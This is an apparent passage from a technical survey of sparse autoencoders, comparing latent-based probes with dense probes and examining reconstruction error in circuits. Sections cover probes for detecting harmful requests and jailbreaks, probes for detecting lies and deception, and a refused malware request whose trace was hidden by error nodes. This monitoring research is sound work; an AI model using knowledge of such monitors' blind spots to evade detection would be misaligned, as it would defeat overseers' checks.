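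Latents are usually compared with a dense probe, a linear classifier trained on the whole activation. If the probe finds a concept in cases that the latents miss, the activation contains information that the latents don't carry. Good detection by either method doesn't show what information the model uses, but poor detection by a latent is strong evidence that it doesn't carry the whole concept.

### How sparse probing works

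Sparse probing trains a classifier on a small number of latents. The researcher runs the model on text with and without the concept, averages each latent's value over the two groups, and keeps the $k$ latents whose averages differ most. A logistic regression then learns a weight $w_j$ for each of them:

$$P(\text{concept}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} w_j z_j\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $b$ is a constant. The probe tests whether one latent tracks the concept when $k = 1$, but only whether the dictionary contains the information in a form that is easy to combine when $k = 100$.

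A dense probe can use everything in the activation, including information the SAE loses, so it should perform better when there is plenty of representative training data. The argument for using latents applies when data is scarce or unrepresentative. A dense probe has thousands of weights, so with only ten training examples it can separate the two groups using almost any incidental difference between the texts. If the dictionary has a latent for the concept, a sparse probe that uses only a few latents has far fewer ways to make this mistake.

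### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this argument on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, spam, ungrammatical sentences and places in Manhattan. They used Gemma 2 9B with SAEs from Gemma Scope and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. All the probes used only the last token of each text, and the sparse probes used 16 or 128 latents.

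Comparing the best of many SAE probes with one dense probe would favour the SAEs, because with enough attempts something wins by luck. The researchers instead asked what SAE probes would add for someone who already had five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks:

1. Train the ordinary methods on the activations and pick the one with the best AUROC on validation data.
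2. Record its AUROC on separate test data.
3. Add the SAE probes to the set, pick the best method on the validation data again, and record its test AUROC.
4. Subtract the first test result from the second.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the task harder in four ways:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
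- They varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They tested probes on text that differed from the training text, using eight datasets. Some of the new text was in another language, and some replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in the first three conditions, and often did worse than logistic regression in the fourth. The tests with wrong labels and shifted text compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data.

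The selection procedure may have been slightly unfair to SAEs when data was scarce. With few examples, most methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe, so it sometimes replaced a better method. But the tie-breaking rule can't explain the result, because SAE probes also scored lower on average than logistic regression in each condition when the researchers compared the two directly.

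In their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels report that SAEs seemed to beat ordinary probes on some very noisy datasets when they compared each method's best test score. This advantage disappeared when they had to choose a method from the validation data, as a real user would, because they could not reliably tell which would do better.

A commenter on the post argues that even a perfect SAE might fail this test, because the researchers used the same layer for every task and the model may not represent every concept as a direction at that layer. A dense probe can make up for this by combining many weakly related directions, which a probe limited to 16 latents can't do. The objection is reasonable, but it is weaker because SAEs also failed on simpler concepts.

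### A latent that missed French

One of the failures involved the simple task of recognising sentences that contain the phrase "living room". The dictionary had a latent with a label about living rooms and parlours. This latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. They then translated the phrase itself into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

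Ablating this latent would therefore have no effect on the French phrase. Gemma might represent the concept of a living room separately in each language, in which case the latent could be a good variable for the English phrase. But its label doesn't include that restriction, and the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet did respond to several languages. A user would have to test each latent to find out whether it is limited to one language.

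The researchers also tried to improve probes on shifted text by removing latents with irrelevant labels. They started with eight latents per task and had a language model rank the labels by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question. Both gains were much smaller than the loss caused by the change of text. The latent ranked last for "living room" had a label about laboratory equipment, but its AUROC on the French sentences was 0.648, slightly above the living-room latent's 0.640.

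High scores could be just as misleading. The latent that best recognised places in Italy scored 0.989, although its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another latent, labelled as responding to mathematical and programming notation, scored about 0.99 on three different news topics. The researchers concluded that it was separating the texts by length. Its scores make it look like an excellent latent for any of the three topics, but if it tracks length, there is little reason to expect that clamping it would make a model write about them.

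### Finding misleading cues in a dataset

Kantamneni and colleagues found latents more useful for examining the data. One latent scored 0.82 at telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. This led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

Kantamneni and Engels could have found this without an SAE. When they ran the ordinary dense probe over more than two million tokens of general text, most of the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation. In their post, they say the latents were considerably easier to use because labels and examples were already available online. They also expect the dense probe to miss a cue that is only the second or third most important, because it gives a single combined score.

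Latents did better than a dense probe on apparently mislabeled sentences in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labeled for whether they are grammatical. About a quarter of the labels in a sample disagreed with the majority vote of three large language models. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the majority vote. All had about the same accuracy overall, but on the sentences with apparently wrong labels, a single latent for ungrammatical text beat a probe on 128 latents, which beat the dense probe. A classifier with one latent has much less capacity than a dense probe to learn the mistakes in its training labels.

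### Harmful intent behind new jailbreaks

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., March 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied a single task of practical importance, detecting whether a user was asking Gemma 2 9B for something harmful. They expected a few well-chosen latents to ignore superficial cues and therefore outperform a dense probe on unfamiliar prompts.

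The training set contained harmful requests and ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests included one of four jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. The set also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that only asked the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The shifted test set used other sources of prompts, two new jailbreaks and new types of harmless lookalikes, such as prompts asking for synonyms of the key words. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 shifted test examples.

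The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the shifted data. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes with five or more latents came close to the dense probe on prompts like those in training but fell further behind it on the shifted data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on general text, so the team wondered whether the training data had included too little chat. Fine-tuning the SAEs on real conversations closed about half the gap. Retraining them from scratch on chat worked about as well, and adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

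To test whether the limit on the number of latents was the cause, the team trained a dense probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction. The table shows how much lower this probe's AUROC was than that of a probe on the original activation.

| SAE | Training data | Held-out data of the same kind | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

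On shifted data, a drop of 0.048 means that the probe misranks about one in twenty pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, instead of about one in a thousand. The drop is hardly noticeable on prompts like those in the training set, so a user who tested the SAE only on such prompts would have missed it. Some of the information that separates harmful from harmless prompts therefore lies in the reconstruction error, which edits to latents cannot change.

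The comparison slightly favored the dense probe. While examining latents, the team noticed that one of those that best separated the two classes was responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the main experiments. This also helped the dense probe, because it might otherwise have learned the same cues.

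### Why the latents fell short

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and suspect that more than one is right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to represent it. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or the dictionary may represent misleading cues just as well as the real concept, so a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the concept than the cues.

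Better SAEs won't help much if the concept itself is complicated, but the "living room" result shows that latents can also fail on a simple concept. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests this more cleanly by using artificial activations built from known features, so every concept is simple by construction. The best SAE design reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting these features, while dense probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common ones. Complexity can't explain that gap, although the result may not hold for real activations.

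In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used artificial activations to test which part of the SAE is at fault. They left certain combinations of concepts out of the training data. With three concepts, for example, the training data might pair the first with the second and the second with the third, while the test data pairs the first with the third. A classifier that learned to use the second concept as a stand-in for the first would fail on the test data.

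In theory, a good dictionary should beat a dense probe at reading concepts. Under superposition, a concept can have its own direction and still be impossible for a linear classifier to read reliably. In the paper's example, 100 of a million possible concepts are active at a time. Recovering them takes about 920 dimensions with a method that exploits sparsity, but about 20,000 with a linear one. Many language models have around 4,000, which would be enough only for the sparse method.

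An SAE's encoder computes all the latent values in one step. A slower alternative searches for the best sparse combination of dictionary directions for each activation separately. When this search used the true directions, it recovered the concepts well enough to classify about 97 per cent of the new combinations correctly, even with 10,000 possible concepts. It did little better than the SAE's own encoder when it used the directions the SAE had learned, many of which pointed substantially the wrong way.

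This matters for editing as well as detection, because an error in a latent's decoder direction directly affects every edit made with it. A latent with a faulty encoder could still steer well.

The true directions in Gemma 2 2B are unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare classifiers on ordinary text. Over eight datasets, average accuracy was 94.6 per cent for a TopK SAE, 95.6 per cent for a dense probe on the activation, and 95.8 per cent for a dictionary learned with the slower search. The dictionary was better than the SAE on all eight datasets, but its average was only 0.2 percentage points above the dense probe's. None of these datasets tests new combinations of concepts, where the theory predicts the larger advantage.

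### Combining evidence from many tokens

The most favourable results for latents come from probes that use more than the last token. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary report from Anthropic in October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful questions about biological weapons. For each latent, they took its highest value anywhere in the prompt, a procedure called max-pooling, so a pathogen mentioned only in the first sentence can still affect the classification.

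With max-pooling, classifiers trained on latents did about as well as those trained on raw activations, or slightly better, on test prompts written by a language model. Their advantage was larger when the team translated the prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded them as base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. On these altered prompts, the latent classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better. The team had also trained the SAEs on extra biology text, which improved results on most test sets.

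Latents may have had an advantage because max-pooling suits them better than it suits raw activations. The highest value of a pathogen latent across a prompt indicates whether the topic came up at all, whereas the highest value of one entry of an activation vector means little. A fairer comparison would use a dense method that can also use the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues built one, called an attention probe. It learns one vector to weight the tokens and another to score them, and outputs the weighted average of the scores.

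The comparison covered 60 of the study's datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the ordinary methods 2.2 per cent of the time. Max-pooling raised this to 19.6 per cent, but adding attention probes to the ordinary methods lowered it to 8.7 per cent. These percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46, so the underlying counts may be small. On the task about places in Manhattan, AUROC was 0.780 for the dense probe on the last token, 0.805 for max-pooled latents and 0.872 for the attention probe.

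Tillman and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, reached a more positive conclusion without making that comparison. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* studied harassment, violence, false answers and film-review sentiment in GPT-4o. Max-pooled latents generally beat a dense probe on the last token, except on sentiment, where the last token seems to hold most of the information. But when training and test data differed, the latents did worse than the dense probe in two of four cases.

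Tillman and Mossing also added a question to the end of the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and trained a dense probe on the last token. This probe needed less training data than the latents and did about as well when data was plentiful. Combining it with an SAE brought no substantial gain. They suggest that the question makes the model collect the relevant information at the last token, much as max-pooling collects it from outside the model. If so, the advantage of max-pooled latents comes largely from using more of the text.

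Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise note that some positive results for SAE classifiers come from comparisons with dense probes on the last token. They caution that this may not explain every disagreement, because the studies also differ in their models, data and ways of choosing latents.

### An exception in a commercial product

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) found an advantage for latents even against attention probes. It describes a system for finding names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the Japanese company's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the system had to be trained on artificial data, but it had to work on real messages in English and Japanese.

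Classifiers on SAE latents from Llama 3.1 8B found more of the personal details in real messages than dense or attention probes did. They marked the exact boundaries of a detail as well as a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task, but the fine-tuned model did better when partial matches counted. Rakuten deployed the SAE classifiers.

Goodfire builds interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result, but its researchers say it surprised them and suggest several reasons for it. The change from artificial to real messages may have been larger than in earlier studies. The classifiers judged each token separately instead of a whole prompt, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama does not officially support. In a separate comparison on data like the training set, the latents had no advantage in English. The researchers also point to their small dictionary, with eight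 latents for each dimension of the activation. That explanation is less convincing because Kantamneni and colleagues found that varying the dictionary size from about 16,000 latents to a million made little difference to their probes.

The result shows that latents can be useful inputs to a classifier. It is weaker evidence about whether single latents are causal variables, because the classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and nobody edited the latents it relied on.

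### Results from 2026 and the number of latents needed

Newer studies mostly find that probes on latents perform nearly as well as dense probes but do not beat them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared the two for detecting lies in Gemma 2 27B and found dense activations slightly better overall. Latents helped some probes in one setting, where deception overlapped with other signals related to harm. A new SAE design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat older ones on SAEBench's probing datasets, but only slightly on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues.

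Dense probes also make mistakes, so a latent that disagrees with one is not always wrong. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), linear probes for deception responded to irrelevant cues and flagged honest answers as deceptive. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved the AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe.

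Latents look better when the comparison allows only one unit. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which used four text datasets and Gemma 3 4B, the best single latent classified 89.1 per cent of the texts correctly, compared with 83.7 per cent for the best single item from an untrained dictionary built from the model's raw dimensions. The SAE had concentrated more of each concept in a single latent, which is what someone editing a concept needs. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues also found single latents that detected concepts almost as well as difference-in-means.

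How much one latent leaves out depends on the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) predicted when GPT-2 small would fail to name the indirect object of a sentence. The table shows the AUROC of classifiers using different numbers of latents.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 latent | 0.839 |
| 10 latents | 0.837 |
| 20 latents | 0.872 |
| 50 latents | 0.920 |
| 100 latents | 0.927 |
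| All 24,576 latents | 0.933 |
| Whole activation | 0.929 |

The dictionary as a whole preserved the information, but it took between 50 and 100 latents to predict failure as well as the activation did. Editing only the top latent would leave unchanged dozens of others that also help predict failure.

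## How much of the model's behaviour runs through the reconstruction error

When someone edits a latent and keeps the reconstruction error, the model still uses whatever the error contains. If little of that affects the output, the latents are a nearly complete set of controls, but if a lot of it does, part of the model's behaviour can't be controlled by editing latents, even with a perfectly labelled dictionary. The drop in probe accuracy on reconstructions showed that the error can contain useful information, but not how much of it the model uses.

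### Unexplained variance and unexplained effect

Researchers usually measure the error as unexplained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction misses. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, it was between 1 and 15 per cent for the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M. In the Gemma 2 2B experiments of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, it ranged from 6 per cent at layer 0 to 53 per cent at layer 22.

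Unexplained effect is the share of the model's output that depends on the reconstruction error, and it can be much smaller or much larger than the unexplained variance. One Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B misses 25 per cent of the variance, according to Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page. Yet replacing the activation with its reconstruction raises the model's cross-entropy loss only from 2.94 to 3.05 nats. This loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so the rise means that *p* falls by about 10 per cent on a typical token. OpenVLA's SAE missed only 0.1 per cent of the variance, but the robot failed every task when the reconstruction replaced the activation.

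The same page gives the SAE a score of 0.99 for preserving the model's performance, but the rise in loss is more informative. The score compares the rise of 0.11, a 10 per cent drop in probability, with the damage from ablating the whole activation, which raises the loss to 12.44. That is almost exactly the loss from guessing uniformly among Gemma's 256,000 or so tokens, so nearly any reconstruction would score well by comparison.

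### Splitting a change in output between latents and error

To find out how much one particular output depends on the error, one can split it into contributions. Let $m$ be the output of interest, such as how much more probable the model finds "are" than "is" (as a difference of log-probabilities). Let $x_0$ be the activation on a baseline input, with latent values $z_j^0$ and error $e^0$. If $g$ is the gradient of $m$ at $x$, then to first order

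$$m(x) - m(x_0) \approx \sum_j \left(z_j - z_j^0\right) g^\top d_j + g^\top\left(e - e^0\right)$$

The decoder's bias cancels because it is the same on both inputs. Each term in the sum is one latent's contribution, except the last, which is the contribution of the reconstruction error.

In the earlier example with $x = (3, 4)$, the two latents contribute (2, 0) and (0, 3.5) to the activation, and the error is (1, 0.5). If the baseline is zero and the gradient is (0.5, 1), the latents contribute 1.0 and 3.5 to the output. The error contributes 1.0, as much as the first latent, for a total of 5.5. The error therefore accounts for 18 per cent of the effect, although its squared length of 1.25 is only 5 per cent of the activation's squared length of 25.

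A different output would have a different gradient, and the share could change completely:

| Gradient | First latent | Second latent | Error | Total | Error's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 18% |
| (1, −2) | 2.0 | −7.0 | 0 | −5.0 | 0% |
| (2, −1) | 4.0 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 75% |

The error's share of the behaviour differs across the three rows even though the activation and the SAE are the same, so a share measured on one task is a poor guide to the share on another. The share can also mislead. In the last row, the contributions of the two latents nearly cancel, so the error makes up most of a small total. If we add up the sizes of the contributions and ignore their signs, the error accounts for only 1.5 out of 9, or 17 per cent.

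The split between the latents' effects and the errors' effects is only as accurate as the linear approximation used to estimate them. Marks and colleagues found the approximation accurate for both in most of Pythia-70M, but it underestimated effects in the earliest layers. They therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the activation and its baseline, which takes more computation but follows the curve of the output more closely.

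### Inserting reconstructions into the model

A more direct test is to drop the error and run the model on the reconstruction alone. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) cites a result from Gao's group at OpenAI that inserting reconstructions into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute.

The damage grows quickly when SAEs replace the activations at several layers at once. When Chen and colleagues did this to Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from Llama Scope, the loss was 3.55 nats with three SAEs and almost 10 with five. The five-SAE loss is worse than that of a model that ignores the context and predicts each token from its overall frequency. With seven SAEs at a different set of layers, the loss was 7.83, so the damage depends on which layers are replaced as well as how many. Compounding errors are probably part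 of the problem, because each SAE learned to reconstruct ordinary activations, but every SAE after the first receives activations that an earlier one has distorted.

Researchers may be able to edit a model at one layer using the reconstruction alone, but to trace a computation through latents at every layer, they have to add the reconstruction errors back or study a model that barely functions.

### Are the errors worse than random ones?

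If an SAE's error is harmless noise, a random change of the same length should affect the model's predictions as much. Wes Gurnee tested this in March 2024 on public SAEs for GPT-2 small. Across two million tokens, he replaced residual stream activations with their SAE reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the original activations. He measured how far each replacement moved the model's predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart.

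The reconstructions shifted the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. Gurnee called these errors pathological. The gap was not a result of SAEs understating latent values. It also remained when he replaced the activation of a single token, so errors building up across tokens could not explain it. The gap varied a lot from token to token, with many reconstructions shifting the predictions about as much as a random point and others shifting them far more. For SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

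However, random directions may be too weak a baseline. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a random perturbation mostly points in directions the model seldom uses. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeats the experiment with more natural perturbations. Each is the difference between two real activations, or between two artificial ones with the same mean and covariance as real ones, scaled to the length of the error.

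The gap mostly disappeared when these perturbations were the baseline. At layer 6, the reconstructions shifted the predictions by nearly the same amount as the differences between artificial activations. The match was less close at some other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. An earlier attempt at a natural baseline had moved each activation towards another one, which also subtracts part of the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim showed that this subtraction has a large effect by itself, so the earlier baseline was too disruptive.

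*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also suggests that reconstructions are mostly normal inputs for the later layers. When researchers gradually move one activation towards another, the output typically stays almost constant at first and then changes sharply. In one comparison, the sharpest change came at about step 41 whether the target was a real activation or an SAE's reconstruction of one, and at about step 52 when the target was random.

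These replies show that SAE errors are not unusually harmful, but they don't show that the errors are unimportant. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a combination of features. SAE errors disturb the model as much as such differences of equal length, which is what we would expect if the errors contained features that the model uses. The original comparison with random noise also suggests this, because the errors would not have done more damage than random noise if the later layers ignored them.

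### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself, using SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts the error from the activation, which splits the error in two:

$$e = Bx + n$$

Here $Bx$ is the linear part of the error, and $n$ is the nonlinear part, which the best linear map cannot predict. The map was fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on 97,000 others.

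According to the paper's summary, about half of the error vector is linearly predictable, though the figure ranged from 15 to 72 per cent of the variance across individual SAEs. The size of the error was much more predictable. A linear function of the activation explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in the error's squared length according to the summary, and 70 to 95 per cent across individual SAEs.

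Because the error is predictable, it is systematic, and Engels and colleagues conclude that the SAE mostly fails to learn large subspaces of the activation. SAEs also understate latent values, but that does not fully explain why the error is predictable. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10 per cent shorter than the activations, but if the linear map were only correcting for this, its predictions would point in almost the same direction as the activations. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

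Larger dictionaries have smaller errors, but their errors are mostly high on the same tokens as those of smaller dictionaries. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, most of the reduction was in the linear part of the error. At a fixed L0, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, though it shrank somewhat at other layers. If this trend continues, adding latents will never remove the whole error.

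Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear part of the error affects the model's output. They inserted the reconstruction into Gemma 2 9B with only the linear or only the nonlinear part of the error added back. Each part recovered loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps recovered slightly more. So the nonlinear part, which wider dictionaries fail to capture, affects the model's output.

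The linear and nonlinear parts of the error seem to differ in content. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. They take this as evidence that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that the original SAE failed to learn. The difference is small, however, and the new SAEs explained less than half of the variance in either part.

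The name "nonlinear error" can also mislead, because the nonlinear part need not be an unusual kind of feature in the model. The error is $x - \hat{x}$, and $x$ is a linear function of itself, so anything nonlinear in the error must come from the reconstruction, $\hat{x}$. For example, the SAE may be switching latents on and off in ways that don't match the activation. Engels and colleagues warn that the nonlinear error is partly a function of the SAE's output.

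The encoder seems to cause little of the reconstruction error. Replacing it with a slower search for the best combination of latents reduced total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Barin-Pacela and colleagues likewise found in artificial data that the learned directions were a bigger problem than the encoder.

Training an SAE on text from the relevant domain reduces its reconstruction error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope's SAEs with ones trained on clinical text. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear, which suggests that they had learned linear directions that the general SAEs had no room for.

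In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), inputs unlike the training data activated more latents and often had larger reconstruction errors. This may partly explain why probes on reconstructions did so much worse on shifted prompts.

### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

A circuit is a graph of the parts of a model that produce some behaviour, with edges for their effects on each other. Circuits built from latents need a place for the part of the activation that the latents miss, so Marks and colleagues gave each SAE an error node at every token. Their method estimates an error node's effect the same way as a latent's, and keeps the node if the effect is large enough. An error node in the finished circuit shows that something important passes through that point, but not what it is.

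They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, with prompts such as "The athlete that the managers like", after which the model should prefer "does" to "do". To measure how much of the behaviour a circuit $C$ explains, they set every node outside it to its average value and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the whole model's preference for the right verb and $m(\varnothing)$ is its preference with every node averaged. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the model.

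Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. This comparison overstates the latents' advantage, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry as much information as hundreds of neurons. So Marks and colleagues also removed the error nodes. Removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model's performance, and adding more latents could not restore it. Removing only those for MLP and attention outputs did less harm. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern using a different method of estimating effects.

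This pattern makes sense because an MLP or attention SAE reconstructs only one layer's contribution, and the residual stream still carries everything else. A residual-stream SAE reconstructs the sum of all earlier contributions, so whatever it misses is missing for every later layer.

The collapse may have occurred because the error nodes held the number of the subject, or because the activations without them were so unusual that the later layers stopped working properly. Another of the experiments shows that the latents were needed too. Ablating only a few of them eliminated the model's performance on the task even with all the errors left in place, so the errors were not enough on their own to produce the right verb.

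### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Newer circuit studies often use transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a few active latents at a time. It therefore replaces a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE only reconstructs the result of a step. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* explains that holding the model's attention patterns fixed makes the direct connections between transcoder latents linear, so effects are much easier to trace.

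In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The latents of these transcoders can contribute to the outputs of every later MLP. When the largest transcoder replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs, with no reconstruction error added back, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only 50 per cent of test prompts. The team had left out prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it.

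To study a single prompt, they therefore add the errors back:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the scale factors that it uses to normalise activations.
2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's latents plus the difference between the real output and the predicted one.
3. Hold the recorded attention patterns and scale factors fixed.
4. Draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible next tokens. An edge is the linear effect of one node on another.

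The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on that prompt, because the errors are specific to it (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an effect can't be traced back past it.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph avoids the errors. The completeness score is the share of the input to each node that comes from latents and tokens, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more (this is different from the completeness of an edit). The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without ending at an error node. The table gives both scores for one example prompt, with dictionaries of 10 million latents.

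| Type of transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score | Influence that starts at error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

The two graphs are almost equally complete at each step, but errors accumulate along a path. If 78 per cent of the input is traceable at each step, only 37 per cent is still traceable after four steps. Paths tend to be longer in per-layer graphs. On another prompt, they averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 in the cross-layer graph.

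The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, and the largest one for Haiku had 21.7 per cent. Errors of that size at each layer can account for a much larger share of the influence on the output, although this share is not directly comparable with unexplained variance. The influence scores also ignore the signs of the effects, so they measure how much the error nodes are involved, not their net effect on the answer.

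Pruning makes the graphs that readers see even less complete. An unpruned graph can have millions of edges, so the team removes nodes with little influence and counts them as error. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and one with 55 nodes, the default setting, had a score of 0.70.

On some prompts, the errors hide almost all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing malware, scrambling the spelling and capitalization of the request, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had activated the latents for refusal. They suggest the prompt was too unlike the transcoder's training data, which is consistent with the larger errors that *At the Edge of Understanding* reports on unfamiliar text.

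Researchers who repeated this work on open models had the same difficulty. In a joint review from August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several laboratories report that error nodes are often too prevalent for anyone to trace the important circuits.

### Why keeping the error is safer but not neutral

Keeping the error separates the effect of an edit from the effect of the reconstruction, as the null edit showed. In the two-latent example with the gradient (0.5, 1), the output before any edit is 5.5. How far it falls depends on what an ablation of the first latent removes:

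| What the edit removes | Activation afterwards | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent's contribution, with the error kept | (1, 4) | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| The latent's contribution and the error | (0, 3.5) | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Everything along the latent's direction | (0, 4) | 4.0 | 1.5 |

If the model uses the whole component along this direction, its real effect is 1.5. Keeping the error makes the latent look less important than the direction is, and dropping it makes the latent look more important. The underestimate is usually the safer mistake when claiming that a latent has an effect, but the more dangerous one when claiming to have removed a concept, because a third of the effect remains.

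The SAE cannot show what the reconstruction error represents, because the error is unlabelled and isn't divided into separate items that one could inspect and switch off. One could still test whether the error carries information about a particular concept by swapping only the error between two inputs. For example, one could replace the error for Paris with the error for Tokyo and leave the latents unchanged. If the model became more likely to name Japan, the error would contain some of the information about the country.

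Keeping reconstruction errors fixed at several layers can make the measured effect of an ablation too small. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* inserts an SAE after every layer of Gemma 2 2B, calculates each error on the original input and holds it fixed while ablating latents. This guarantees that the model's output is unchanged before the ablation. But the fixed errors at later layers come from a run in which the latents were still active, so they can restore some of the information that an ablation at an earlier layer removed.

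Matching the original output also doesn't guarantee that the latents work the way the model does. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the version with transcoders and errors, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. The errors made the two models agree perfectly on the unedited prompt, but that agreement doesn't hold after an edit.

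### Attempts to reduce the error

Training the SAE on the model's output as well as its activations can reduce the damage. Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end training in 2024, adding to the loss the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions from the reconstruction. This takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that adding the KL term for only the last 25 million tokens of ordinary training was enough. On Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, this closed 20 to 50 per cent of the gap in loss between the reconstruction and the original activation.

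A very small adjustment to a trained SAE produced more than half of this gain, and combining several methods added little. Karvonen infers that ordinary training leaves one common source of error that is easy to correct. Correcting it did not consistently make the latents more useful. On SAEBench, ReLU SAEs got better at sparse probing and at RAVEL's edits of single facts but worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier.

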